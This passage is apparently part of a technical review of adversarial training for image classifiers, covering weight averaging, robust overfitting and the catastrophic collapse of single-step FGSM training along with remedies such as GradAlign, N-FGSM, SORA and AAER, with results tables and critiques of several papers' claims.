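Averaging the weights doesn't affect training and needs no extra forward or backward passes, only memory for the averaged copy. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, saw it as a substitute for an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. Training several networks adversarially takes a great deal of compute, and it is unclear which of them to attack. Images that fool one network may not fool the group, while attacking the group gives each network weaker training. Averaging the weights from a single run avoids both problems.

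A month later, Gowal, Qin and colleagues also tried averaging in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Their averaged network reached about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 early in training, measured against a 40-step PGD attack. They suggested combining averaging with fast methods such as random-start FGSM. Researchers have since also used averaging to counter the sudden collapse of one-step training.

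Weight averaging does not stop robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that the averaged network is more robust than the ordinary one but still loses robustness after the learning rate drops. This happens because the average covers only recent weights. With τ = 0.995, a common value, it covers roughly the last 200 updates. That is about half an epoch of CIFAR-10, which has 391 updates at 128 images per batch, so the average soon contains only overfitted weights. A larger τ covers more updates. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) warns that the benefit may depend strongly on τ and on the epoch in which averaging starts. It also reports that well-tuned distillation can prevent robust overfitting without averaging.

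Stutz and colleagues compared AWP and weight averaging under the same conditions. At the end of training, AWP had a robust accuracy of 45.7% and averaging 40.0%. With early stopping, averaging reached 47.0% and AWP 46.4%, a difference too small to mean much on 1,000 images, and averaging doesn't need AWP's extra pass. AWP is therefore the safer choice for a long run with no held-out images for deciding when to stop.

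## The sudden collapse of single-step training and the linearity remedies, from 2020

Training on a single attack step can destroy all of a network's robustness within one epoch, whereas robust overfitting reduces it over dozens. Wong and colleagues named this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. Most researchers have linked it to a loss surface that suddenly stops being nearly linear. GradAlign, a 2020 penalty based on that idea, prevents the collapse but triples the training time. Later methods give similar protection with less computation, and one of the simplest, N-FGSM, adds more random noise.

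### What happens in the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who wrote *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* in 2020, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. At first, training looked healthy. On test images, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so extra attack steps gained almost nothing. Around epoch 23 of 30, this changed within a single epoch:

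| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ε-box. It equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the box, and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. After the collapse, the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the rest of the box. The collapse does not show up in the training loss, because the network has become better at classifying the FGSM images it trains on.

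The collapse leaves a network vulnerable to multi-step attacks even on its training images, whereas robust overfitting reduces robustness only on new images. Preventing one failure doesn't prevent the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that networks protected from collapse still lost a little test robustness when trained for longer. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, notes that researchers usually treat the two as distinct, but argues that both involve memorising particular training patterns too strongly.

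### When it happens

The danger grows with the radius. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii and attacked each at its own training radius, using 50 PGD steps and 10 restarts. The table gives average robust accuracy over three runs, and the number of forward-backward passes that each weight update needs:

| Training | Passes per update | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
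|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random-start FGSM | 2 | 66.1 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Free, 96 epochs | 1 | 62.5 | 46.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| MultiGrad | 4 | 66.8 | 47.3 | 33.9 | 16.4 |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 67.1 | 48.1 | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 67.1 | 48.1 | 36.4 | 27.7 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 | 9.6 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 68.3 | 51.3 | 39.9 | 32.2 |

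All methods except Free ran for 30 epochs. MultiGrad computes the gradient at three random points before taking its step. The figure for GradAlign is based on its training time because some of its passes take longer than ordinary ones.

At a radius of 4/255, the choice of method hardly matters. Plain FGSM works up to 6/255 in this set-up. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start extends the limit to 9/255, but robust accuracy falls to 0% at 10/255. Two-step PGD also collapses in some runs at the largest radii. On SVHN, random-start FGSM already fails at 6/255.

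Training length and architecture also affect whether FGSM training collapses. De Jorge and colleagues cite two groups who found that longer schedules make random-start FGSM more likely to collapse. In Lin's experiment at 16/255, it collapsed in the ninth epoch. With plain FGSM at 8/255, the ResNet-18 scored zero, but VGG-16, an older architecture without a ResNet's shortcut connections, reached 44.0%. VGG-16 collapsed at 10/255.

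The results on ImageNet conflict. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.6% robust accuracy for plain FGSM and 0.1% for random-start FGSM. de Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.1% for plain FGSM and 16.5% for the random start. Near the limit, runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently, and ImageNet training takes too much computation to repeat many times. Neither result is strong evidence about which method is safer there.

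Stopping training just before the collapse is a poor remedy. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, it gave 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD, and it often considerably lowered clean accuracy.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start works by spreading the training examples over the whole box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with ten-step PGD, setting every pixel of the finished perturbation to −ε or +ε. The network never trained on points inside the box, yet it reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD. So variety inside the box is not necessary when the attack is good.

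They proposed that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter on average. For d pixel values and a step α of up to 2ε, the expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

With Wong's step of 1.25ε, the formula gives 0.79dε², equivalent to moving every pixel by about 7/255 instead of 8/255. The linear approximation is more accurate at this shorter distance from the image. With α = 2ε, the formula gives dε², the same as plain FGSM, because every pixel reaches an edge wherever it starts. This agrees with Wong's experiment, in which a step of 16/255 brought robust accuracy back to zero.

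If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as random-start FGSM. With a step of 7/255 and no randomness, it reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random-start version. With a step of 8/255, plain FGSM reached only 36.4%, even with early stopping. The drawback of the shorter step is that the network never trains on the outer part of the box of perturbations it is meant to resist.

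### A collapse caused by one filter

The collapse also occurs in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. Three filters changed little, but the fourth became a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours, and its weights kept growing.

Such a filter strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. A simple version multiplies a pixel by 4 and subtracts the four pixels next to it. On a patch of uniform colour, the output is zero at any brightness. If an attacker raises the centre pixel by 10/255 and lowers its four neighbours by the same amount, the output rises by 8 × 10/255, or about 0.31.

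In the trained network, the fourth filter's output was mostly negative on clean images, so the ReLU activation after it set most values to zero. Adding random noise made nearly half of them positive. Each value that switches on adds a new term to the image gradient, so the gradient with noise pointed in a very different direction from the gradient without it. Setting this one filter to zero raised the alignment between the two gradients from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible, so they looked for a remedy for the whole network.

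### GradAlign

GradAlign adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to ordinary FGSM training:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(x + \delta_{FGSM}) + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta))\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random point in the ε-box, drawn separately for each image. LLR had to search for the point where the linear prediction was worst, but one random point is enough for GradAlign to detect the collapse, because by then the gradient nearly everywhere in the box differs from the gradient at the image.

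Suppose an image has two pixels, with gradient (3, 1) at the image and (3, −1) at the random point. The cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so the GradAlign penalty is 0.2. Making both gradients ten times larger leaves this penalty at 0.2 but raises the squared difference that CURE penalises from 4 to 400. The GradAlign penalty therefore does not flatten the loss. It is meant to keep the single step accurate, while training on the FGSM examples flattens the loss.

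Older penalties can do the same job at moderate radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added each one to FGSM training, averaging over five runs:

| Penalty added to FGSM training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared size of the gradient | 77.5 | 46.7 | 56.4 | 13.6 |
| CURE | 80.2 | 47.3 | 62.4 | 25.4 |
| GradAlign | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |

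At 16/255, the penalty on gradient size worked in some runs and failed in others. CURE was reliable and kept four points more clean accuracy than GradAlign, but was 3.5 points less robust.

GradAlign's results held up under AutoAttack, with 44.5% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 42.8% for random-start FGSM. At 16/255 it scored 20.6%, eight points less than under PGD, so the PGD figures overstate robustness at large radii. Training stayed stable even at 32/255, although clean accuracy was only 23%.

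Its main drawback is speed. Like LLR, it needs double backpropagation, which made training take about three times as long as with FGSM. At 8/255, it therefore has no speed advantage over two-step PGD, which needs three ordinary passes per update and is slightly more robust.

The weight λ is also harder to set than it first appeared. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, any value between 0.25 and 4 worked well. But at 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that the default of 0.2 failed to prevent collapse on a long training schedule, and they needed 0.632. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, so the learning-rate schedule probably matters as well as the number of epochs. On SVHN with a wide residual network, de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting at 6/255 or above, and many runs produced models that predicted the same class for nearly every image.

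### Local linearisation in a single step

In 2022, Zhuorong Li and Dawei Yu returned to the prediction error from LLR in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*. Their method, SEAT, adds this penalty to single-step training:

$$J = \lambda\,\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)\big|, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The attack starts at a random point and takes one sign step that increases the margin loss and J together. The weight update then reduces J and the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image. A version called SEAT-FL uses a technique called flooding, which replaces the cross-entropy L with |L − b| + b. Once the loss falls below the small constant b, training pushes it back up, so the network can't fit its training images perfectly.

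Li and Yu blamed the collapse on FGSM's fixed step size and argued that the penalty in effect introduces a scaled one. For an image with n pixel values, they stated the bound

$$\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)\big| \le \Big(\varepsilon + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

where ‖δ‖₂/√n is the typical change per pixel, which shrinks and grows with the perturbation. The proof does not work. It assumes that the loss rises by exactly ε‖∇L‖₁, which is true only if the loss is already linear. It also replaces the L2 length of the gradient with the L1 length divided by √n, as if the second were larger, when it is never larger. For the gradient (1, 0), the L2 length is 1 and the replacement is 0.71. The algorithm itself takes an ordinary step of fixed size α, so the case for SEAT rests on its experiments.

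| Training, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 78.0 | 45.1 | 41.5 | 1.3 | 30 |
| GradAlign | 79.5 | 46.8 | 44.1 | 3.3 | 30 |
| SEAT | 79.4 | 49.6 | 44.3 | 1.5 | 30 |
| SEAT-FL | 78.9 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 1.5 | 30 |
| TRADES | 81.0 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 13.2 | 100 |

Under PGD, SEAT outperforms GradAlign by 2.8 points and slightly outperforms TRADES. Under AutoAttack, its lead over GradAlign shrinks to 0.2 points, and TRADES is the most robust of the five methods. Flooding adds another 1.5 points, perhaps by reducing ordinary overfitting, since the penalty on non-linearity is the same in both versions.

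Li and Yu claimed that their method, SEAT, matches ten-step training at 3% of the computation. SEAT took 45 minutes in total, 3.4% of the 1,320 minutes for ten-step TRADES, but TRADES ran for more than three times as many epochs. Per epoch, SEAT took 11% of the time. Even that is surprisingly little, because the objective needs gradients at the clean image, the random start and the attacked image. An update should therefore take at least three passes, plus double backpropagation if the weight update goes through ∇L(x). FGSM needs two passes, yet SEAT's epochs took only 15% longer than FGSM's.

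### Testing linearity with loss values

ELLE avoids gradients in the penalty altogether. Rocamora, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting* (2024). It draws two random points x_a and x_b in the ε-box and a third point x_c on the line between them, at a random fraction w of the way. If the loss is linear, its value at x_c is the weighted average of its values at the two ends. ELLE penalises the squared difference:

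$$E = \big(L(x_c) - (1-w)\,L(x_a) - w\,L(x_b)\big)^2, \qquad x_c = (1-w)\,x_a + w\,x_b$$

For the one-pixel loss that changes by δ − 12δ², with x_a at δ = 0 and x_b at δ = 0.1, the changes in loss at the two ends are 0 and −0.02, which average to −0.01. At the midpoint, δ = 0.05, the change is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. The gap between this change and the average is 0.03, so the penalty is 0.0009.

The penalty contains only loss values, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to update the weights. It requires running the network at three extra points, which, with the two passes of FGSM, makes about five passes per update. *SORA* (2026) found that ELLE stayed robust on difficult datasets where many single-step methods collapsed, but took substantially more time or memory.

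### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

de Jorge and colleagues prevented the collapse without any penalty. Random-start FGSM clips the finished perturbation back to the ε-box, so a large random start leaves little room for the attack. Suppose ε is 8/255 and the noise has moved a pixel by +12/255. If the gradient's sign is positive, FGSM takes the pixel to +20/255 and clipping returns it to +8/255. Clipping the noise alone would have given the same result, so the attack step contributed nothing.

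N-FGSM treats the noise as a change to the training image, like cropping or flipping it, and attacks the noisy image:

$$x_{aug} = x + \eta, \qquad x' = x_{aug} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_{aug})\big)$$

Each entry of η is random between −2ε and +2ε, and the result is not clipped to the ε-box, so a pixel can end up 3ε from its original value. An update needs two passes, the same as random-start FGSM, and takes a third of GradAlign's time. De Jorge and colleagues say ten-step PGD takes ten times as much compute as N-FGSM. That is right for the attack alone, but a whole update takes 11 passes with PGD and 2 with N-FGSM, a factor of 5.5.

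N-FGSM matched GradAlign at 8/255 and did slightly better at larger radii. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM scored 44.4% and GradAlign 44.1% at 8/255, and 30.5% and 28.7% at 12/255. Ten-step PGD training still scored higher under the PGD test, by 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 at 16/255. N-FGSM also had lower clean accuracy than random-start FGSM at 8/255, 80.6% against 84.1%.

The noise has to grow with the attack step. With a step of 10/255 at ε = 8/255, noise of up to ε/2 led to collapse, while noise of up to ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy. Longer FGSM steps without noise failed at every size. Noise without an attack step gave little protection except at small radii. The default noise of up to 2ε worked in most experiments, but the largest radii sometimes required noise of up to 3ε or 4ε, or a shorter step.

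On the long schedule from the robust-overfitting experiments, N-FGSM did not collapse, but its robust accuracy fell from 48.5% at its best to 36.6% at the end. Even the best checkpoint barely improved on the 48.1% reached by training for 30 epochs.

### Is linearity still the explanation?

N-FGSM contradicts the idea that noise helps by shortening the perturbation. Its perturbation has an expected squared length of 7dε²/3, equivalent to moving every pixel by 12.2/255 when ε is 8/255. Plain FGSM moves each pixel by only 8/255, yet it collapses. The experiment at 7/255 showed that shortening the step helps, but noise must also have some other effect.

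The broader claim, that single-step training works while the loss is nearly linear, still holds. de Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around test images at the end of training. Networks trained with N-FGSM and GradAlign had similarly smooth loss surfaces, while those trained with plain and random-start FGSM had badly distorted ones. They suggested that strong noise implicitly regularises the loss, in line with older theory that connects training on noisy inputs to a smoothness penalty. Noise may do this by making the attacked image hard to predict, so the network can't lower its training loss by bending the surface at a few points.

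Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simplified GradAlign in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* by aligning the network's raw scores on clean and noisy images instead of its gradients. This halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment, and the noise alone still prevented the collapse.

Successful single-step methods therefore seem to share a nearly linear loss, whether or not they penalise curvature. It is less clear whether curvature causes the collapse, because plots of finished networks can't separate cause from effect. GradAlign is better evidence for a causal role, because it changes gradient alignment directly and the collapse disappears, though the penalty could also be constraining the network in other ways.

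### SORA: choosing the step from the curvature

*SORA*, by Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, uses curvature to decide how far to step instead of trying to reduce the curvature to zero. They first tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many lengths. Its accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to resist steps of the lengths it trained on and little else, which they called epsilon overfitting. De Jorge and colleagues had seen a related effect when simply shrinking random-start perturbations by random amounts prevented collapse at every radius they tried.

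The best step length for a curved loss follows from how quickly the slope falls. Let g be the gradient at the random start, p its sign, and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. The slope along the step is ‖g‖₁ at the start and pᵀg′ at the end. If it falls steadily over a step of length α₀, it reaches zero, and the loss peaks, at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - p^\top g' / \|g\|_1}$$

For the one-pixel loss δ − 12δ², the slope is 1 at the image and 0.52 at δ = 0.02. The formula gives 0.02/0.48 = 0.042, which is exactly where the loss peaks. If the slope doesn't fall, SORA uses its maximum step of 2ε.

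Measuring curvature normally requires second derivatives, but here two gradients are enough, and training already computes nearly all of both. The attack supplies g, and extending the weight update's backward pass to the image gives g′, as in Free training. Because g′ is available only after the attack is over, SORA applies the measurement to the next batch, using a running average of the slope ratio over roughly the last 20 batches. This assumes that the loss has similar curvature across batches, which is plausible because the collapse affects nearly all images at once. An update needs two passes, as in random-start FGSM.

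The step for each pixel value is then a random number between 0 and α*. This makes the formula approximate, because α₀ stays fixed at 0.02 while the actual steps vary. SORA also starts from random noise and, like N-FGSM, does not clip the result to the ε-box.

The cosine between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, can warn of the collapse. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Those 50 batches are about an eighth of an epoch, which is enough time for an automatic correction. GradAlign's cosine fell at about the same time but requires an extra gradient.

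SORA's clearest advantage was on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures. The table compares it with other fast methods, including AAER, which penalises attacked images whose loss is lower than that of the clean image. All networks are ResNet-18s trained at 8/255:

| Training | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
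| FGSM | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
| AAER | 81.4 | 1.9 | 48.3 | 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, SORA's lead is mostly in clean accuracy. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM and AAER lost nearly all their robustness. SORA used the same settings throughout, and each other method used the best single configuration from earlier work, so part of the gap reflects how well those settings transfer to medical images. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings, but report that none worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets.

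The adaptive step accounts for most of the result. Removing it lowered accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random step lengths lowered it by only 0.2 points, which is weak support for the idea that variety in step length is crucial. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive step barely adapted, because the formula gave the maximum value for all but a few early batches. SORA on CIFAR-10 therefore amounts to single-step training with unclipped noise and random step lengths, which is close to N-FGSM.

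## Later explanations of the collapse: features, triggers and drifting weights

When single-step training collapses, the loss surface stops being nearly linear, but this observation does not explain why training makes it nonlinear. Later work has looked for a cause in individual training images, the features of the data, the attack's perturbations and the movement of the weights. The feature-based explanation has the strongest support because its experiments deliberately cause a collapse. The other three describe the collapse in useful detail and have led to remedies, but they leave more doubt about the cause.

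### Attacked images with a lower loss

FGSM can overshoot where the loss is curved and lower the loss it is meant to raise. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call the resulting input an abnormal adversarial example. When the attack starts from a random point, they compare the loss at that point with the loss after the step.

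They counted these examples while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255. A few appeared early in training. In epoch 9, when training collapsed, their number rose 19-fold, and an epoch later it was about 66 times the earlier level. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 batches, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

Lin and colleagues proposed a vicious circle, in which a slightly distorted loss surface produces abnormal examples and training on them distorts it further. This is plausible because each update lowers the loss at the attacked point, which deepens an existing dip. Leaving abnormal examples out of training delayed the collapse, as expected, but did not prevent it. Abnormal examples also occur in multi-step training, which normally does not collapse, so they are not enough on their own to cause a collapse.

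Their remedy, AAER, adds a penalty for abnormal examples to the loss. If n of the m images in a batch are abnormal, the penalty is

$$\frac{n}{m}\Big[\lambda_2 D + \lambda_3 \max\big(V_{abn} - V_{norm},\, 0\big)\Big]$$

Here D is the average drop in loss on the abnormal images, and V_abn and V_norm are the average squared changes in the network's raw scores during the attack step for abnormal and normal images. Suppose that 16 of 128 images are abnormal, D = 0.3, V_abn = 2.0 and V_norm = 0.8. With λ₂ = 7 and λ₃ = 3.25, the values used at 16/255, the penalty is 0.125 × (2.1 + 3.9) = 0.75.

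The term in V matters most for preventing the collapse, since training collapsed without it. Removing D lowered robust accuracy only from 23.9% to 23.3%, though clean accuracy fell by eight points. The fraction n/m can't prevent a collapse alone, because a count changes in jumps and provides no gradient, but it keeps the penalty small when few images are abnormal. Removing this fraction cut clean accuracy to 16.7%.

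The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random-start FGSM + AAER | 43.2 | 17.0 | 5.4 |
| N-FGSM | 44.4 | 19.1 | 6.8 |
| N-FGSM + AAER | 44.8 | 20.2 | 8.5 |
| GradAlign | 44.8 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps (20 at 32/255) | 47.0 | 22.3 | 11.5 |

AAER prevented the collapse and added only 2% to the training time. But N-FGSM without any penalty was more robust than random-start FGSM with AAER at every radius. Adding AAER to N-FGSM improved it by about a point or less at 8/255 and 16/255.

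Lin and colleagues also chose new values of λ₂ and λ₃ for each dataset, and usually for each radius. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they reported that N-FGSM with AAER scored 20.9% under PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reproduces benchmark results in which the same method scored 8.7% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so some runs must have failed.

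### Causing a collapse by planting a feature

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, changed the data instead of the training method. They gave each CIFAR-10 class a coarse pattern v of +1 and −1 values and added it, scaled by β, to every image of that class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

They then trained with plain FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images does not collapse. The network did not use patterns much weaker than ε. Patterns much stronger than ε gave 100% clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. When the pattern strength β was close to ε, training collapsed.

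The size of the patterns may explain this. The pattern alone is enough to classify clean images, but an attacker with ε = 6/255 can shrink it from β = 8/255 to 2/255. The photograph's own light and dark areas can outweigh a signal that faint, so robust classification also requires features of the photograph.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked which features the networks used by testing them on the original images and on images with the wrong class's pattern. The network from ordinary training relied on the patterns alone, and its accuracy was near zero when they were wrong. The PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the photographs. The FGSM network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, after which it relied on the patterns alone.

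They also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on 100 training images. This curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD before epoch 8. It then levelled off under PGD but increased sharply under FGSM, ending about 100 times as high. Their explanation is that combining the two kinds of features requires a more non-linear function. The added curvature makes FGSM ineffective, and once the attack no longer penalises reliance on the pattern, the network stops using the harder features.

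A control experiment supports this explanation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed each photograph's component along the patterns, so nothing in the photograph could outweigh the patterns. A classifier could then be robust using the pattern alone whenever β was larger than ε. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse for any combination of β and ε they tried.

These experiments show that the structure of the data can cause a collapse, which plots of finished networks could not. They are less conclusive about natural images, where nobody has identified the corresponding features. On unaltered CIFAR-10 at 8/255, curvature followed a similar course, but that is only a correlation. Removing fine detail from the images was a more direct test:

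| Training | Robust, original | Robust, filtered | Clean, original | Clean, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 78.6 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 29.2 | 28.4 | 68.0 | 66.9 |

The filter prevented the collapse at 8/255 without changing the attack or the loss, but it failed at 16/255, so fine detail can't be the only kind of feature involved. Planting random patterns also caused a collapse. GradAlign and N-FGSM could prevent this collapse too, but they needed stronger settings for some values of β.

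### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues linked robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share, and they found a more extreme loss of these features after a collapse. For each class, they multiplied every feature in the network's last layer by its weight in that class's score and averaged the results over attacked test images. They then computed the cosine between the averages for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. For ten classes, the total can range from 0 to 90.

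In PGD training at 8/255, this total fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end. It was 2.1 after a collapse in single-step training. They concluded that the loss of shared features is an underlying mechanism in both kinds of overfitting.

The single-step comparison covers only three checkpoints, too few for the timing to establish this for the collapse. The measure also uses attacked images, and a collapsed network misclassifies nearly all of them, so the low total may result from lost robustness. That explanation fits the account of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, in which the network drops harder features after FGSM has stopped working.

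Wei and colleagues offered no remedy for the collapse. Softened labels helped preserve shared features in multi-step training, but in Pan's experiments heavy label smoothing did not stop plain FGSM from collapsing.

### The perturbation as a backdoor trigger

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives those images a chosen label. The trained network then assigns that label to any image with the trigger. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding to every training image a pattern that indicates its correct label. A network trained on such data learns the patterns and fails on clean images.

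*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the collapse is a weak form of the second case. It proposes that FGSM perturbations contain a component common to all images of a class, and that the network uses this component as a trigger. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin's group described in 2016.

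Zhao and colleagues' measurements only partly support the idea that the perturbations reveal the label. In a healthy network trained at 16/255, perturbations for different classes had clearly different distributions, but in a collapsed network the distributions overlapped completely, which is the opposite of what one would expect. They interpret the overlap as evidence that a separate pathway through the network handles perturbations, and suggest that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training.

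To test for a trigger, they kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and penalised new perturbations that resembled it. At 16/255, this raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of random-start FGSM from 0% to 14.8%, and that of FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from perturbations accumulated over earlier epochs, from 0.1% to 22.2%. But the penalty acts on the input gradient, so it might prevent the collapse by changing the shape of the loss instead of removing a trigger. The printed formula also contains the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the code presumably uses a smoother substitute.

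Zhao and colleagues derived two remedies from the analogy. One is to train a collapsed network on clean images for an epoch, as people do to remove backdoors. This restored healthy training, but the collapse tended to recur. The other penalises extreme weights, which they had observed in collapsed networks:

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{w \in W_l} \exp\!\Big(\frac{|w - \bar w_l|}{\bar w_l + \alpha} - \eta\Big)\,|w - \bar w_l|, \qquad \eta = 10$$

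Here w̄_l is the mean absolute weight in convolutional layer l, and α is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential barely penalises ordinary weights. It equals 0.007 for a weight that lies five times w̄_l from the mean, 1 at ten times and 148 at fifteen times.

With this penalty, all three runs avoided collapse at 16/255, and final AutoAttack accuracy was 15.7% for random-start FGSM and 22.2% for FGSM-MEP. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping extreme weights prevented it only sometimes.

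The best evidence for the analogy is that the same penalty also worked on unlearnable data. It raised clean accuracy from 10.1% to 86.5% with patterns of 6/255, but accuracy reached only 46.6% with patterns of 8/255, compared with 86.3% for adversarial training. Suppressing extreme weights could help for other reasons, though. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the filter with the growing weights caused the collapse by amplifying noise, which required no trigger.

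### Weight drift

Pan's preprint studies the collapse by tracking the network's weights. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, saving both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. With a decay of 0.9995, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates. The collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

In one 100-batch interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged network's robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

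Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

$$w(a) = \bar w + a\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

Pan recomputed the FGSM attack at each point along each path and measured the training loss, which varied by at most 7.5%. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% relative to its starting value.

The optimiser doesn't correct the drift because each update follows the slope of the training loss, which is close to zero along the path. The training loss uses FGSM images, so it rises only if FGSM finds the new weaknesses. Suppose the worst loss in the ε-box rises from 1 to 3, but FGSM still finds a point with a loss of 1. The training loss then stays at 1, so the update doesn't undo the change. This is the gradient masking that Tramèr's group described in 2017, observed here as the weights move.

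Pan also suggests that random noise carries the weights along this flat direction and cancels out in the running average. These assumptions are incompatible, because noise that accumulates is a random walk, and the average of a random walk over its whole history still has a third of the final variance. A safer explanation is that the average lags behind the weights. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four cases and never in the other seven. In all nine CIFAR-100 cases with usable records, the average collapsed 1 to 29 epochs later.

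### Resetting to the average

Pan's remedy uses this delay. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best so far, the averaged weights replace the current ones. Accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but it dropped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse.

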